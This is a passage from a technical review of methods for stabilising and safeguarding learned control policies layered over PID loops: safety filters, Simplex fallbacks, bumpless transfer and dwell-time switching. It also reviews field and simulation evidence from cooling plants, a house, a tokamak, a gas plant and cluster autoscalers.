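Passivity is a demanding condition that the earlier inner loop with two lags does not meet, so an increasing r does not guarantee stability there. With r(s) = Ks and a negligible p, that loop is still stable only for K below 2/τ. The analysis also leaves out measurement noise.

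Cui and colleagues simulated 20 vehicles that had to reach a common speed. An unrestricted network trained on six-second runs seemed stable for about ten seconds and then diverged, while the structured controller reached the target speed. In simulations of traffic and a power grid, the structured controller improved transient performance by at least 30% compared with the best linear controllers.

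A policy can instead leave the PI formula alone and choose its gains. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe tuners whose choices a program projects onto a set of gains known to keep the loop stable. If the layer above the two lags is a PI controller, this set is

Kᵢτ < 2(1 + Kₚ)

for positive gains. With τ = 60 seconds and Kₚ = 0.5, Kᵢ must stay below 0.05 per second.

The set of stabilizing gains depends on a plant model. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) derives the set for a first-order model of a robot joint and checks the derivative gain by simulation. When running experiments without a controller is too risky, *UQ-ACE* (2026) tests candidate gains against the uncertainty left after earlier closed-loop trials. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) instead gives a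 fixed reward of −1 to gains that fail a stability test, which discourages a language model from proposing them but does not exclude them.

All these tests treat the gains as constant. *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges that such a test does not guarantee stability while the gains are changing, just as switching between two stable policies can cause instability. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* therefore keeps the gains fixed throughout each 200-second trial, which slows learning.

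Building a PID formula into a policy does not guarantee stability if the gains are unrestricted or restricted to the wrong range. On a simulated chemical reactor, the policy of Bloor and colleagues scored −1.33, compared with −1.77 for a fixed PID controller and −2.08 for a plain neural network. However, both the policy and the fixed controller became unstable near the reactor's maximum output, where the correct proportional gain is much smaller and may even be negative. Adding that region to the training stabilised the response in the test but did not prove that the policy would always be stable.

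### Blending with a linear controller

Zhang and Capel (2020), in *LEOC*, combine a linear controller G with a learned policy H according to the distance from an operating point:

π(x) = r(x)G(x) + (1 − r(x))H(x), where r = 1/(1 + d)²

Here d is the squared distance from the operating point, with a weight for each variable. At the operating point, r is 1 and its slope is zero, so the blend has the same output and slope as G. If G stabilises the plant near this point, so does the blend.

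On a simulated pendulum, a plain policy settled an average of 1.8° from upright. The blend had practically no steady error and behaved almost exactly like the linear controller. The blend took no longer to train, but the designer needed an accurate local model to calculate G.

The theorem does not give the size of the region in which the guarantee holds, which may be tiny. For example, if dx/dt = x + u, G = −3x and d = x², the linear controller alone stabilises the plant from any starting point. But if H can push outwards with a strength of 10, the blend may push the plant away from the origin at x = 0.1, where H has a weight of only 2%. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (2026) goes further and describes every controller with this kind of local guarantee as a linear feedback plus a learnable Youla-type part.

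### When another loop is retuned or saturates

Most of these theorems treat everything except the learned layer as one plant. They cover the whole stack only if the plant model includes the other loops, with their integral terms and timers. A policy that needs the full state, as MAD does, must be able to read those values too. Retuning a loop then changes the plant:

| Method | What it assumes about the other loops | When the guarantee survives retuning |
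|---|---|---|
| Capped gain | A limit on how much they amplify signals | If the cap is below the limit for the new settings |
| Quadratic constraints | A linear model with limited uncertainty | If the uncertainty includes the new settings |
| MAD with a model | They are stable and the model is accurate | If the model error is small enough for the filter's gain |
| Contraction | Local slopes of the plant at every moment | If the limits on the network's slopes allow for the new dynamics |
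| Learned PI functions | They and the plant are passive together | If they remain passive |
| Gain tuning | A model that gives the set of stable gains | If the gains are also in the new set |
| Blending | A linear model near the operating point | If G still stabilises the plant there |

In the gain-tuning example, Kₚ = 0.5 and Kᵢ = 0.04 per second are stable for τ = 60 seconds. If someone slows the inner loop to τ = 120 seconds, Kᵢτ rises from 2.4 to 4.8, above the limit of 3, and the loop becomes unstable although the policy has not changed.

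The effect of saturation depends on which signal reaches its limit. Clipping a MAD policy's output does no harm, because it only makes u smaller. But the policy must calculate the disturbance from the executed value, or the part removed by clipping will appear as a disturbance. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) builds the clipping into the policy, and *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also accounts for limits on the plant's state during training.

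Actuator saturation in a lower loop is more serious. With learned PI functions, a setpoint beyond the actuator's reach has no equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply and the integral winds up. On an unstable plant, saturation can also invalidate the assumption that the other loops are stable on their own. In the earlier reactor example, no MAD filter can make the guarantee global, because the reactor runs away once it is too hot for full cooling to bring the temperature down. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* notes that conventional controllers that work from every starting state are rare in practice, so the engineer usually has to calculate how far the plant may stray and keep the policy from pushing it further.

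## Limiting, overruling and replacing the policy at run time

A stability guarantee built into the policy can stop holding when someone retunes another loop, so engineers also add protections that do not depend on how the policy was trained. The mildest clips or smooths every command. A safety filter changes only the commands that would lead out of a safe set, and a fallback controller replaces the policy. All three can disturb the control stack.

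### Range limits, rate limits and low-pass filters

A range limit clips the policy's output to a fixed interval. This limits how far the policy can push the plant, as the earlier bound for capped corrections showed, but the output can still jump from one end of the interval to the other.

A rate limit bounds how fast the policy can change its output. In the inner loop with two lags of τ = 60 seconds, a setpoint that moves at most R °C a minute stays within 2Rτ of the measured temperature if the loop starts settled. At 0.5 °C a minute, the largest gap is 1 °C. But the policy could move the setpoint by 30 °C in an hour, so a range limit is needed as well.

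A low-pass filter lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. In the simplest version, the filtered setpoint r follows the policy's output p according to

T dr/dt = p − r

In the earlier example of a jittery setpoint, a filter with T = 30 seconds would shrink the actuator's movements from 10 percentage points to less than 0.2. The filter does not limit the range, because a constant policy output eventually passes through in full.

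The filter also delays the policy's corrections, which uses up phase margin. It delays a wave of frequency ω by arctan(ωT). For the layer that integrates the error above the two lags, the effect depends on how fast the layer already is:

| Filter time constant T | Phase margin at Kτ = 0.2 | Phase margin at Kτ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 68° | 21° |
| 30 seconds | 63° | 5° |
| 60 seconds | 58° | Unstable |

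At Kτ = 1, the loop becomes unstable once T exceeds about 42 seconds. Adding a filter to remove a policy's fast jitter may therefore introduce a slow, growing oscillation.

A rate limit can also add lag, but only when the policy requests large changes. If the policy outputs the setpoint itself, the executed setpoint can lag a large, fast swing by up to a quarter of a cycle. The loop can therefore pass every test with small disturbances and still oscillate after a large one. A policy that outputs changes to the setpoint avoids this problem because the limit clips each change without delaying it. The integrating layer above the two lags works this way, and it is stable for every Kτ below 2 with or without a rate limit.

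### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves a command alone unless it would lead out of a safe set. Many filters use a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the safe set, like the barrier function introduced earlier. For a plant that follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives the condition on the action u as

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

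The first term is the rate at which h changes, and α again limits how fast h may fall near the edge. Every safe state must have at least one action that satisfies the condition. The filter then executes the satisfying action closest to the one the policy proposed.

Suppose chilled water must stay above 4 °C. The building warms the water by 0.5 °C a minute, and the chiller cools it by u °C a minute, so dx/dt = 0.5 − u. With h = x − 4 and α(h) = 0.2h, the condition becomes

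u ≤ 0.5 + 0.2(x − 4)

A faulty policy requests 1.5 °C a minute at every temperature:

| Water temperature | Most cooling allowed | Cooling executed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 1.7 °C a minute | 1.5 °C a minute |
| 9 °C | 1.5 °C a minute | 1.5 °C a minute |
| 6 °C | 0.9 °C a minute | 0.9 °C a minute |
| 4 °C | 0.5 °C a minute | 0.5 °C a minute |

The water starts at 10 °C and cools to 9 °C in the first minute without any correction from the filter. The filter then reduces the cooling more and more, so ten minutes later the water is at 4.7 °C, and it never falls below 4 °C.

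This calculation assumes that the filter acts continuously. If it acted every six minutes, it would still allow 1.5 °C a minute at 9 °C, and the water would be at 3 °C by the next check. Digital filters therefore need a condition on the predicted next state. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a condition that limits how much h may fall in a single step. This limit determines how the plant behaves near the edge of the safe set.

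The action must also affect h immediately. This is a problem for a policy that writes setpoints, because a new setpoint changes the water temperature only after the inner loop has responded. The action then does not appear in the condition, so the filter cannot correct it. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) attributes rapid switching and safety violations to such inactive filters, and reports that its remedy reduced both in simulations and on a quadrotor drone. The certificates based on timescale separation instead treat the inner loop as settled and add a margin for the resulting error.

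A filter can also hold the plant in a safe but useless state. Suppose a fan vibrates dangerously between 40 and 45% speed, and the policy wants to raise the speed from 35 to 50%. The filter holds the speed at 40%, although 50% would be safe. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and trajectories that grow without bound.

### The Simplex architecture

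The Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 1996 report, pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler fallback controller. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give its switching rule in this form:

- If the policy's action leads to a predicted state in the set S, the system executes it.
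- Otherwise, the system executes the fallback controller's action.

S has to be smaller than the set of allowed states because it contains only states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits. An engineer can calculate S in advance, or the controller can test membership by simulation at each step. In a pendulum task, Hamilton and colleagues simulated one step with the policy's action and then up to 100 steps under the fallback. If any simulated state broke the limit, the fallback took over.

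The earlier reactor example shows why the switch to the fallback has to come early. Once that reactor was more than 7 °C above its operating point, even full cooling could no longer bring its temperature down. If the temperature had to stay within 12 °C of the operating point, switching at 12 °C above it, or even at 8 °C, would be too late.

Suppose the system checks the policy every ten seconds, and the policy proposes to turn off all the extra cooling until the next check. If the excess is 5 °C, it would rise to 6.5 °C by then. The fallback could still recover from that, so the system allows the action. If the excess is 6 °C, it would rise to 7.6 °C, which is too high for the fallback to recover from. The fallback must therefore take over immediately, while the reactor is still 6 °C below its limit.

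The simulation must also cover a long enough period. From 7.6 °C, the excess rises to only 8.7 °C after one minute of full cooling, so a one-minute simulation would show no violation, even though the excess passes 12 °C about a minute later.

All this assumes that the fallback can take over at any moment. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. The work recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points during tests and comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan. In a cooling plant, such a test might switch off the policy while a second chiller is starting.

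### Chattering at the boundary

When a policy keeps pushing towards a limit, a safety filter may alternate rapidly between correcting it and letting it act, which engineers call chattering. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) explains that chattering lowers performance and can cause the violations that the filter should prevent. The filter's guarantee depends on a plant model, which may be inaccurate for rapid input changes that engineers did not include when they identified it.

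In the chilled-water example, suppose a Simplex system checks the policy once a minute, and its fallback simply switches the chiller off. The policy cools the water from 5 to 4 °C in one minute. Its next action would take the water to 3 °C, so the fallback switches the chiller off for two minutes, until the water is back at 5 °C and the system allows the policy's action again. The water stays within its limit, but the compressor starts every three minutes and wears out, and the neighbouring loops receive a new disturbance every minute or two.

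If the system returned control to the policy only at 7 °C, the compressor would start every nine minutes. The barrier filter avoids this cycling in this example because it reduces the cooling gradually. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* extends the filter's prediction horizon so that the filter makes corrections earlier, before the plant reaches the safety limit.

### The jump at handover

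Even a single switch to a fallback PI controller can disturb the plant if the controller's integral term holds an old value. Suppose a chiller's PI controller adds 10 percentage points of compressor output per degree of error, and another 20 points for each degree of error that lasts an hour. The integral term is at 60% when the policy takes over. For two hours the policy keeps the water 0.5 °C above the PI controller's setpoint, which takes only 40% of the compressor's output because the load has fallen.

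If the PI controller keeps calculating in the background, its integral term rises from 60 to 80% and its proportional term adds another 5 points, so the compressor jumps from 40 to 85% at handover. Freezing the integral term at 60% reduces the jump, but the compressor still goes from 40 to 65%.

Bumpless transfer removes the jump by resetting the integral term I at the moment of handover, so that the PI controller's output equals the command already in force:

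I = u − Kₚe

Here u is 40%, Kₚe is 5 points, and I becomes 35%. The compressor stays at 40%, and the integral term then gradually removes the remaining 0.5 °C error. A common alternative feeds the executed command to the PI controller while it is on standby, so that its integral term is always ready for handover. The standard remedy for windup is closely related, because there too the controller's output differs from what the actuator does. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) uses a learning program to tune an anti-windup parameter along with others, but resetting the integral term at handover requires no learning.

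Another solution is to place one shared integrator after the switch. Each controller then outputs a rate of change, so the command itself cannot jump when the system changes controllers.

Returning control to the policy needs the same care. A recurrent policy may still hold an internal state from before the handover, and a policy that writes setpoints may output one far from the current value. A rate limit can turn the setpoint jump into a ramp, but the engineer has to reset or update the internal state separately.

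### How often the system may switch

Bumpless transfer doesn't prevent instability from repeated switching. Two controllers can each stabilise a plant and still destabilise it together, as the two versions of a cooling policy did earlier. Andersen and Hafstein (2025), in *Investigating Average Dwell-Time Constraints on Multiple Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, use a textbook example that works as follows, with time in minutes:

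Policy: dx/dt = −0.1x − y, dy/dt = 2x − 0.1y

Fallback: dx/dt = −0.1x − 2y, dy/dt = x − 0.1y

Under either controller alone, the plant oscillates with a period of 4.4 minutes, and each cycle is about 36% smaller than the last. But if the system switches between them every 1.1 minutes, at the worst moments, the deviation grows by 27% from one switch to the next.

The earlier rule for the time between policy updates also gives a safe switching rate here. With V₁ = 2x² + y² as the policy's measure of the distance from rest and V₂ = x² + 2y² as the fallback's, each measure decays at a rate α = 0.2 per minute under its own controller, and μ is 2. In continuous time, the rule requires the time τ between switches to satisfy

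τ > ln(μ)/α = 0.693/0.2 ≈ 3.47 minutes

Andersen and Hafstein's numerical search gives almost the same value, 3.52. The bound is nearly exact for this plant, because switching every 3.33 minutes at the worst moments still makes the deviation grow by about 1% per switch.

A fixed dwell time forbids any switch before τ has passed. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that this is stricter than necessary. They allow N switches in a period of length t as long as

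N ≤ N₀ + t/τ_D

where τ_D is the average dwell time and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts. For any bounded and closed set of linear systems that all decay at some minimum rate, they prove that a large enough τ_D guarantees exponential stability for every N₀.

With N₀ = 5 and τ_D = 4 minutes, the example system may switch up to 20 times in an hour, but it recovers more slowly. A burst of five switches could multiply the measure by as much as 2⁵ = 32. Afterwards, the guaranteed decay rate is only 0.2 − 0.693/4, or about 0.027 per minute. At that rate, the measure takes 26 minutes to halve, compared with 3.5 minutes without switching.

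An average dwell time suits a Simplex system because a fixed dwell time can force a dangerous controller to stay in control. Hespanha and Morse warn that the state of a nonlinear plant may grow without limit before the dwell time is over. A better rule lets the fallback take over at once and delays only the return to the policy. Each cycle has two switches, one to the fallback and one back to the policy, so if the fallback always stays in control for at least seven minutes, the average time between switches is above 3.47 minutes however soon the fallback has to take over again.

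Hespanha and Morse also show that a performance comparison can enforce the average. Their supervisor scores each candidate controller by how well the plant model behind it has predicted recent measurements, and switches only when another score is better by a factor of 1 + h. With m candidates and a weighting that forgets old squared errors at a rate 2λ, the average dwell time is at least

ln(1 + h) / (2λm)

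For two candidates, h = 0.5 and λ = 0.01 per minute, this is about ten minutes.

For a neural network, the difficulty is finding α and μ. The theorem extends to nonlinear systems, but only if the engineer has a suitable measure for each controller. The theorem also requires every controller to be stable alone, which the engineer cannot assume of a policy they distrust. In the example, suppose the measure could instead grow at a rate of 0.3 per minute under a faulty policy, and the policy ran for two minutes before the fallback took over. The fallback would then have to run for about ten minutes each time to offset the growth and the two switches.

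### Sharing control and taking it back

A system can also blend the two controllers' commands and change their weights, instead of switching between controllers. Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control*, tested this on a simulated fuel-cell plant that produces hydrogen or electricity. Cascaded PID controllers regulated the temperature at the cell stack's outlet. A policy trained with the TD3 algorithm calculated its own command in parallel, and the plant received a weighted sum of the two commands.

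The weights depend on short-term trends and recent performance, with newer results counting more. As the policy starts to outperform the PID controllers, it gradually takes over. If its performance falls, the PID controllers regain full control. Training covered a series of changes in the hydrogen target and switches between maximum hydrogen and maximum electricity production.

According to Bhattacharyya, performance during training fell no lower than the level expected of the PID controllers, and the policy eventually surpassed them. It also learned faster than with traditional online methods. When the policy performed badly under an unfamiliar operating condition, the system returned to the PID controllers. The conference abstract gives no numbers for these results, so they support the principle but don't show how large the gain was or how quickly control returned.

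Two earlier versions used the same idea. *Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control* (Alastanos, Hedrick and Bhattacharyya, 2022) used a simulated chemical reactor and weighted the policy by the policy's own estimate of its return. The handover therefore depends on an estimate that may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. *Augmented Control Using Reinforcement Learning and Conventional Process Control* (2023) instead compared the recent performance of both controllers on the fuel-cell plant.

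Blending the policy's command with a PI controller's can hide a large jump at handover. Suppose a valve must be 60% open, and the policy, with a weight of 0.8, commands 50%. The PI controller, with a weight of 0.2, raises its command until the error is zero, which happens at 100%, since 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60. Performance looks perfect, but if the system then returns full control to the PI controller in one step, the valve jumps from 60% to 100% open. To prevent this, the system must either reset the integral term as before or change the weight slowly enough for that term to adjust.

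A fall in performance is also a late warning. It comes soon enough for a temperature that drifts over an hour, but in the reactor example the controller has to give up control before the error becomes large. A performance trigger therefore can't replace the Simplex test on a plant that can run away.

### Whether the policy comes to depend on its filter

A policy trained behind a safety filter may never learn to avoid the limits by itself. Hamilton and colleagues tested this in simulation. They trained 880 policies, ten for each combination of task, algorithm and type of protection, and evaluated them with the protection on and off.

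The clearest case of policies depending on their protection came from a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task. Policies trained with PPO behind a Simplex system that simulated the fallback docked in 92% of runs with the protection on and 34% with it off. When training included a small penalty for each intervention, they docked in 73% of runs with it on and 46% with it off. On the pendulum task, policies trained with the same algorithm and type of protection succeeded in every run, with the protection on or off. Results also varied between policies that differed only in their random starting point.

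Success rates alone can be misleading. In the same docking task, with a safe set calculated in advance, Hamilton and colleagues also counted how often the policies broke the speed limits once the protection was off:

| Training with PPO | Docked, protection on | Docked, protection off | Violations per run, protection off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No protection, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
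| Protection, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Protection, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |

Policies trained with protection but no penalty docked almost as often when the protection was removed, but they constantly broke the limits. Policies trained with neither protection nor a penalty behaved almost the same way, so the violations in this test came mostly from the missing penalty and little from the protection itself. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward generally matters more than protection during training, and that penalising interventions makes policies less likely to depend on the protection.

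However, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce performance. If the filter prevents every violation and interferes no more than necessary, a policy trained behind it converges to the best policy that respects the limits. The proof assumes a perfect filter. It also concerns the policy and filter together, so it is compatible with the docking results, which show what happens once the protection is removed.

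*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) accepts that a policy may become dependent on the filter but considers this harmless as long as the filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats cooperation with the filter as an advantage, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. It stresses that training and deployment must use the same filter.

In a control stack, that condition is hard to maintain for years. An operator may switch the filter off during maintenance, or an engineer may change a limit or replace the filter's plant model. Each change puts the policy in an environment it has not trained in, as the altered actions discussed earlier do. Before deployment, engineers can check whether the policy depends on the filter by running it in a simulator with the filter off and counting violations, as Hamilton and colleagues did. During operation,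 they can log how often the filter intervenes. If it intervenes at most steps, the filter is effectively controlling the plant, and its chattering, delays and model errors constantly affect the other loops.

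## Evidence from plants, buildings and computing clusters

Engineers have run learned layers above real conventional controllers in cooling plants, an occupied house, a fusion machine and a gas plant. The evidence for computing clusters comes from simulation. These tests measured energy use and control performance much more closely than effects on neighbouring controllers.

### Four real stacks and their protections

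In the two cooling plants that Luo and colleagues controlled with Trane, the policy took over from the rules that normally choose the setpoints and sent new values every five minutes. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The policy was subject to 59 limits on its actions, in addition to the 24 limits on plant measurements.

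The rule-based sequence of operations remained available as a fallback and took over automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permissible action. The researchers and Trane could also switch the policy off by hand, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. The fallback could take over at once, but the return to the policy was slow, consistent with the earlier switching rule.

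Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested a slower policy in a house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The house had a heat pump and electric backup heaters that started in stages. The manufacturer's controller set the compressor and fan speeds to track the thermostat's setpoint. Every hour, the learned policy planned the next 24 hours with a simple thermal model of the house and sent the next planned temperature, rounded to the nearest half degree, to the thermostat. A fixed rule blocked setpoints below 17 °C. The policy started as an imitation of the existing controller, and after the first day it updated its model and cost weights every midnight.

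The fastest of the four stacks is at DIII-D, a tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields) in San Diego. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a framework that runs learned models and controllers above the machine's existing control algorithms. One controller, a policy trained in a simulator, requested heating power from particle beams and microwaves every 50 milliseconds. The existing algorithms turned its beam requests into on/off pulses. Such algorithms can also reject requests that exceed their limits. PACMAN clipped every command to a fixed range and sent no command if an essential sensor had failed or if two controllers made conflicting requests to the same actuator.

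The fourth stack is at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, Aramco and Yokogawa installed several learned agents in the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. Such units wash the gas with a liquid called amine, then clean the amine with steam for reuse. The companies trained the agents in a simulator and introduced them step by step in different parts of the unit. They connected the agents to the existing control system and left its interlocks intact. The article does not say how often the agents act, or whether they write setpoints or drive valves directly.

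### Energy savings and their baselines

Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the policy and the rules for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the policy with the rules only within each group. The policy used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. They show the limits on plant measurements for one experiment, in which the policy stayed within them about as often as the rules did.

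Engineers had improved the rules before the test, which made the baseline stronger than an average plant's. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. When the equipment ran near full capacity, the policy had fewer choices. Both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, so neither covered a full year.

These savings cover only the chiller plant. The policy sometimes kept the supply water at its upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), which may have made the buildings' fans use more energy, as in the earlier example. The savings for the buildings as a whole may therefore have been smaller.

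In the Indiana house, the policy used 20.9% less energy than the normal thermostat schedule after adjustment for weather (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%). The interval is wide partly because the test had only 23 usable days with the policy, in early 2025. The 65 baseline days came from the winter of 2022–23.

Much of this saving came from keeping the house cooler. The indoor temperature averaged 18.3 °C with the policy and 19.9 °C in the baseline period. When Mulayim and colleagues compared energy use at equal differences between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving fell to 8.0%, with an interval of 4.1 to 11.9%. They also tested a model predictive controller, which planned in a similar way but did not update its model of the house during operation. It saved 18.1% before this adjustment and 11.3% after it. Neither saving differed significantly from the learned policy's.

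The occupants reported discomfort three times during the month, first on the second day, when the policy let the house get too cold. It then quickly gave comfort more weight. The other two reports came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C. The 17 °C limit prevented dangerous cold but not discomfort. A standard formula predicted that 14% of people would be dissatisfied with the temperatures under the policy, compared with 7% under the baseline and the 10% that practitioners usually accept as a maximum.

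At Fadhili, the agents reduced amine and steam consumption by 10 to 15% and power use by about 5%, according to the companies' own preliminary results. Engineer Live gives no baseline, test period or uncertainty, so a change in the incoming gas, for example, could account for part of the reduction. If the agents save amine by circulating less of it, the unit may have less spare capacity when the gas suddenly becomes more acidic.

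Field evidence for homes is still limited. Mulayim and colleagues count four earlier peer-reviewed tests of reinforcement learning in homes, totaling 43 days. They also cite a recent comparison in a commercial test building, where a learned policy saved 48% and a predictive controller saved more than 50%. Failures there often came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms.

### An autoscaler with a stronger competitor

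A change of baseline can remove almost all of a learned controller's advantage. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show this in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* by retesting a learned autoscaler that Rossi and colleagues published in 2019. An autoscaler decides how much computing capacity a service gets, for example by changing the number of running copies, or replicas. This one stores its estimates in a table and keeps learning while it runs.

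All the tests were simulations. Each controller handled the same 30 stretches of workload, and a single penalty score combined missed service targets (weight 0.90), computing resources (0.09) and configuration changes (0.01). In one test, every controller received its readings ten seconds late.

The baseline supplied with the simulator was a simple threshold rule. With a ten-second delay, such a rule keeps adding replicas after there are enough, and later keeps removing them after there are too few. In the simulation, the number of replicas swung between its lower and upper limits, and the service repeatedly became heavily overloaded. The learned policy's cost was 965 units lower than the rule's. For scale, the learned policy's total cost without the delay was 204 units.

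Khilji and colleagues then used a comparator modelled on the autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for managing such clusters. This controller has two protections against oscillation:

- **Deadband.** It ignores utilisation within 10% of the target. With a target of 50%, it does nothing between 45 and 55%.
- **Stabilisation.** Before it removes replicas, it looks back over the last 300 seconds and keeps the highest number recommended in that time.

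For example, if four replicas run at 60% utilisation and the target is 50%, the formula gives 4 × 60/50 = 4.8, so the controller runs five. If a late reading then shows 30%, the formula gives three. The controller keeps five until the higher recommendation is more than five minutes old, so one misleading reading cannot remove capacity.

With this comparator, the learned policy's advantage under delay fell from 965 to 23 units, and it lost in the other three conditions. Positive numbers in the table mean that the learned policy was cheaper:

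| Condition | Against the threshold rule | Against the Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −86 | −32 |
| Readings 10 seconds late | +965 | +23 |
| Some requests take unusually long | −106 | −52 |
| Falsified readings for the policy | −91 | −37 |

The result held across eight combinations of target and stabilisation time. The policy's advantage under delay did not exceed 62 units in any of them, and with a target of 60% or higher, the conventional controller performed better than the policy even under delay.

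The combined cost also did not show how often the policy changed the service's configuration. Under normal conditions, the policy made about 1,500 changes per stretch of workload, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight of these changes from 0.01 to 0.30, the threshold rule's lead became almost five times as large. In a real cluster, the software that places replicas and distributes requests would have to respond to many of these changes, an effect the simulation did not measure.

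### Why seven failed predictions do not show robustness

Khilji and colleagues also tested the learned controllers DeepRM, which allocates computing resources to jobs, and Decima, which schedules jobs made up of dependent steps. Before the tests, they registered nine predictions, one for each of the three controllers under each of three disturbances: late readings, a workload with more extreme job sizes or durations, and falsified readings. They expected each learned controller to deteriorate more than the comparator supplied with its software. Seven predictions failed, which could suggest that learned controllers tolerate these disturbances well.

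The scoring does not support that conclusion. A prediction failed if the learned controller was still ahead under the disturbance, regardless of how its lead had changed. For example, DeepRM's lead in mean slowdown (how much longer jobs take than they need to) shrank from 24.5 under normal conditions to 23.6 with falsified readings, but the prediction still counted as failed. Both successful predictions concerned the Rossi policy, which was already behind the threshold rule without any disturbance.

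A learned controller can also stay ahead because its comparator fails. All three predictions about late readings failed, each for a different reason:

- The Rossi policy won because the threshold rule oscillated.
- DeepRM's comparator did nothing in 68.6% of the steps because of how the test handled delayed choices. A different way of handling them reduced DeepRM's lead by 63%.
- Decima won clearly at the planned delay setting, even against a stronger scheduler. At a quarter of that setting, however, it lost to the original comparator in 24 of 30 runs.

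Decima's published 21% improvement came from a live cluster, and the released software cannot reproduce that comparison. The reproducible improvement was 3.0% over the comparison scheduler supplied with the software. Decima may well be a good scheduler, since it beat the stronger scheduler in all four conditions tested.

The Rossi policy's result also depended on whether it could keep learning. When Khilji and colleagues froze it, it went from leading by 965 units under delay to trailing by 234. Even under normal conditions, the frozen policy's cost was 609 units instead of 204. An operator who freezes such a policy as a precaution may therefore get a much worse controller.

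Falsified readings changed about 70% of DeepRM's decisions but hardly affected its overall result. Khilji and colleagues suspected that many of the available actions might be almost equally good, but when they tested this by restricting the choice of actions, they found no support for it. Without a known reason for this tolerance, an engineer cannot assume that it carries over to another cluster.

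The failed predictions show that these comparisons cannot establish whether learned controllers are fragile, partly because the simulators leave out much of what disturbs a real cluster, such as competition for shared hardware and irregular scheduling delays.

### Operating modes and slow actions in the cooling plants

In the cooling plants of Luo and colleagues, the policy's actions had effects on different timescales. Water flow reached a new setpoint within about five minutes, roughly the time between the policy's updates. Changing the number of running chillers had much longer effects, because each chiller could switch on and off only once every two hours. The policy's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. At 10:00, for example, the policy might switch off a second chiller because one was enough for the next 15 minutes. If the load then required both chillers at 11:30, the two-hour rule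 could still prevent the second from restarting.

Luo and colleagues therefore used hand-written rules to set the number of chillers and let the learned model choose the remaining actions. They left out the order in which chillers take turns, because it could change only every few weeks. The savings thus came from a mixed controller in which conventional rules handled the decisions that changed least often.

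Some plants also have two operating modes: mechanical cooling, in which compressors cool the water, and free cooling, in which cold weather cools it and the compressors stay off. The two modes have different actions and limits. The policy always produced values for both modes, and the plant used only those for the current mode.

This keeps the software simple, but changing the mode also changes the plant that the policy controls, so a stability margin calculated for one mode may not hold in the other. A setpoint could also drift for hours while it is ignored, then take effect suddenly when the mode changes. A rate limit on the executed setpoint would prevent such a jump.

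Other parts of the stack changed during the trial. Engineers modified the software that translated the policy's actions into equipment commands several times. Sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when technicians recalibrated them. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the common supply pipe. The policy learned to request 47 °F from the chiller to obtain the upper limit of 45 °F in the pipe. This saved energy, but if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same request would produce water 2 °F above the limit until the policy adjusted.

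Daily retraining helps with such changes only if the model learns what the actions do. Early models' predictions largely didn't depend on the actions, because the old rules had rarely varied many of the setpoints. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from the policy's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the rules. The policy also chose an exploratory action 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day, to add the variation missing from the old data.

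Before deploying a new model, the team changed one action at a time and compared the predicted response with what engineers expected, for example the change in energy use when a chiller's setpoint moves by 0.5 °F. The combined score from these comparisons became the main criterion for deployment. This test is useful after retraining, but it does not measure the policy's local gain.

### Planned and executed heating in the Indiana house

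The learned layer in the Indiana house planned heating power but could send the thermostat only a temperature setpoint. It measured the temperature in the return-air duct, while the thermostat used a coarser sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often reached its target and stopped the heating early, so the house used less energy than planned and the learning program received misleading data.

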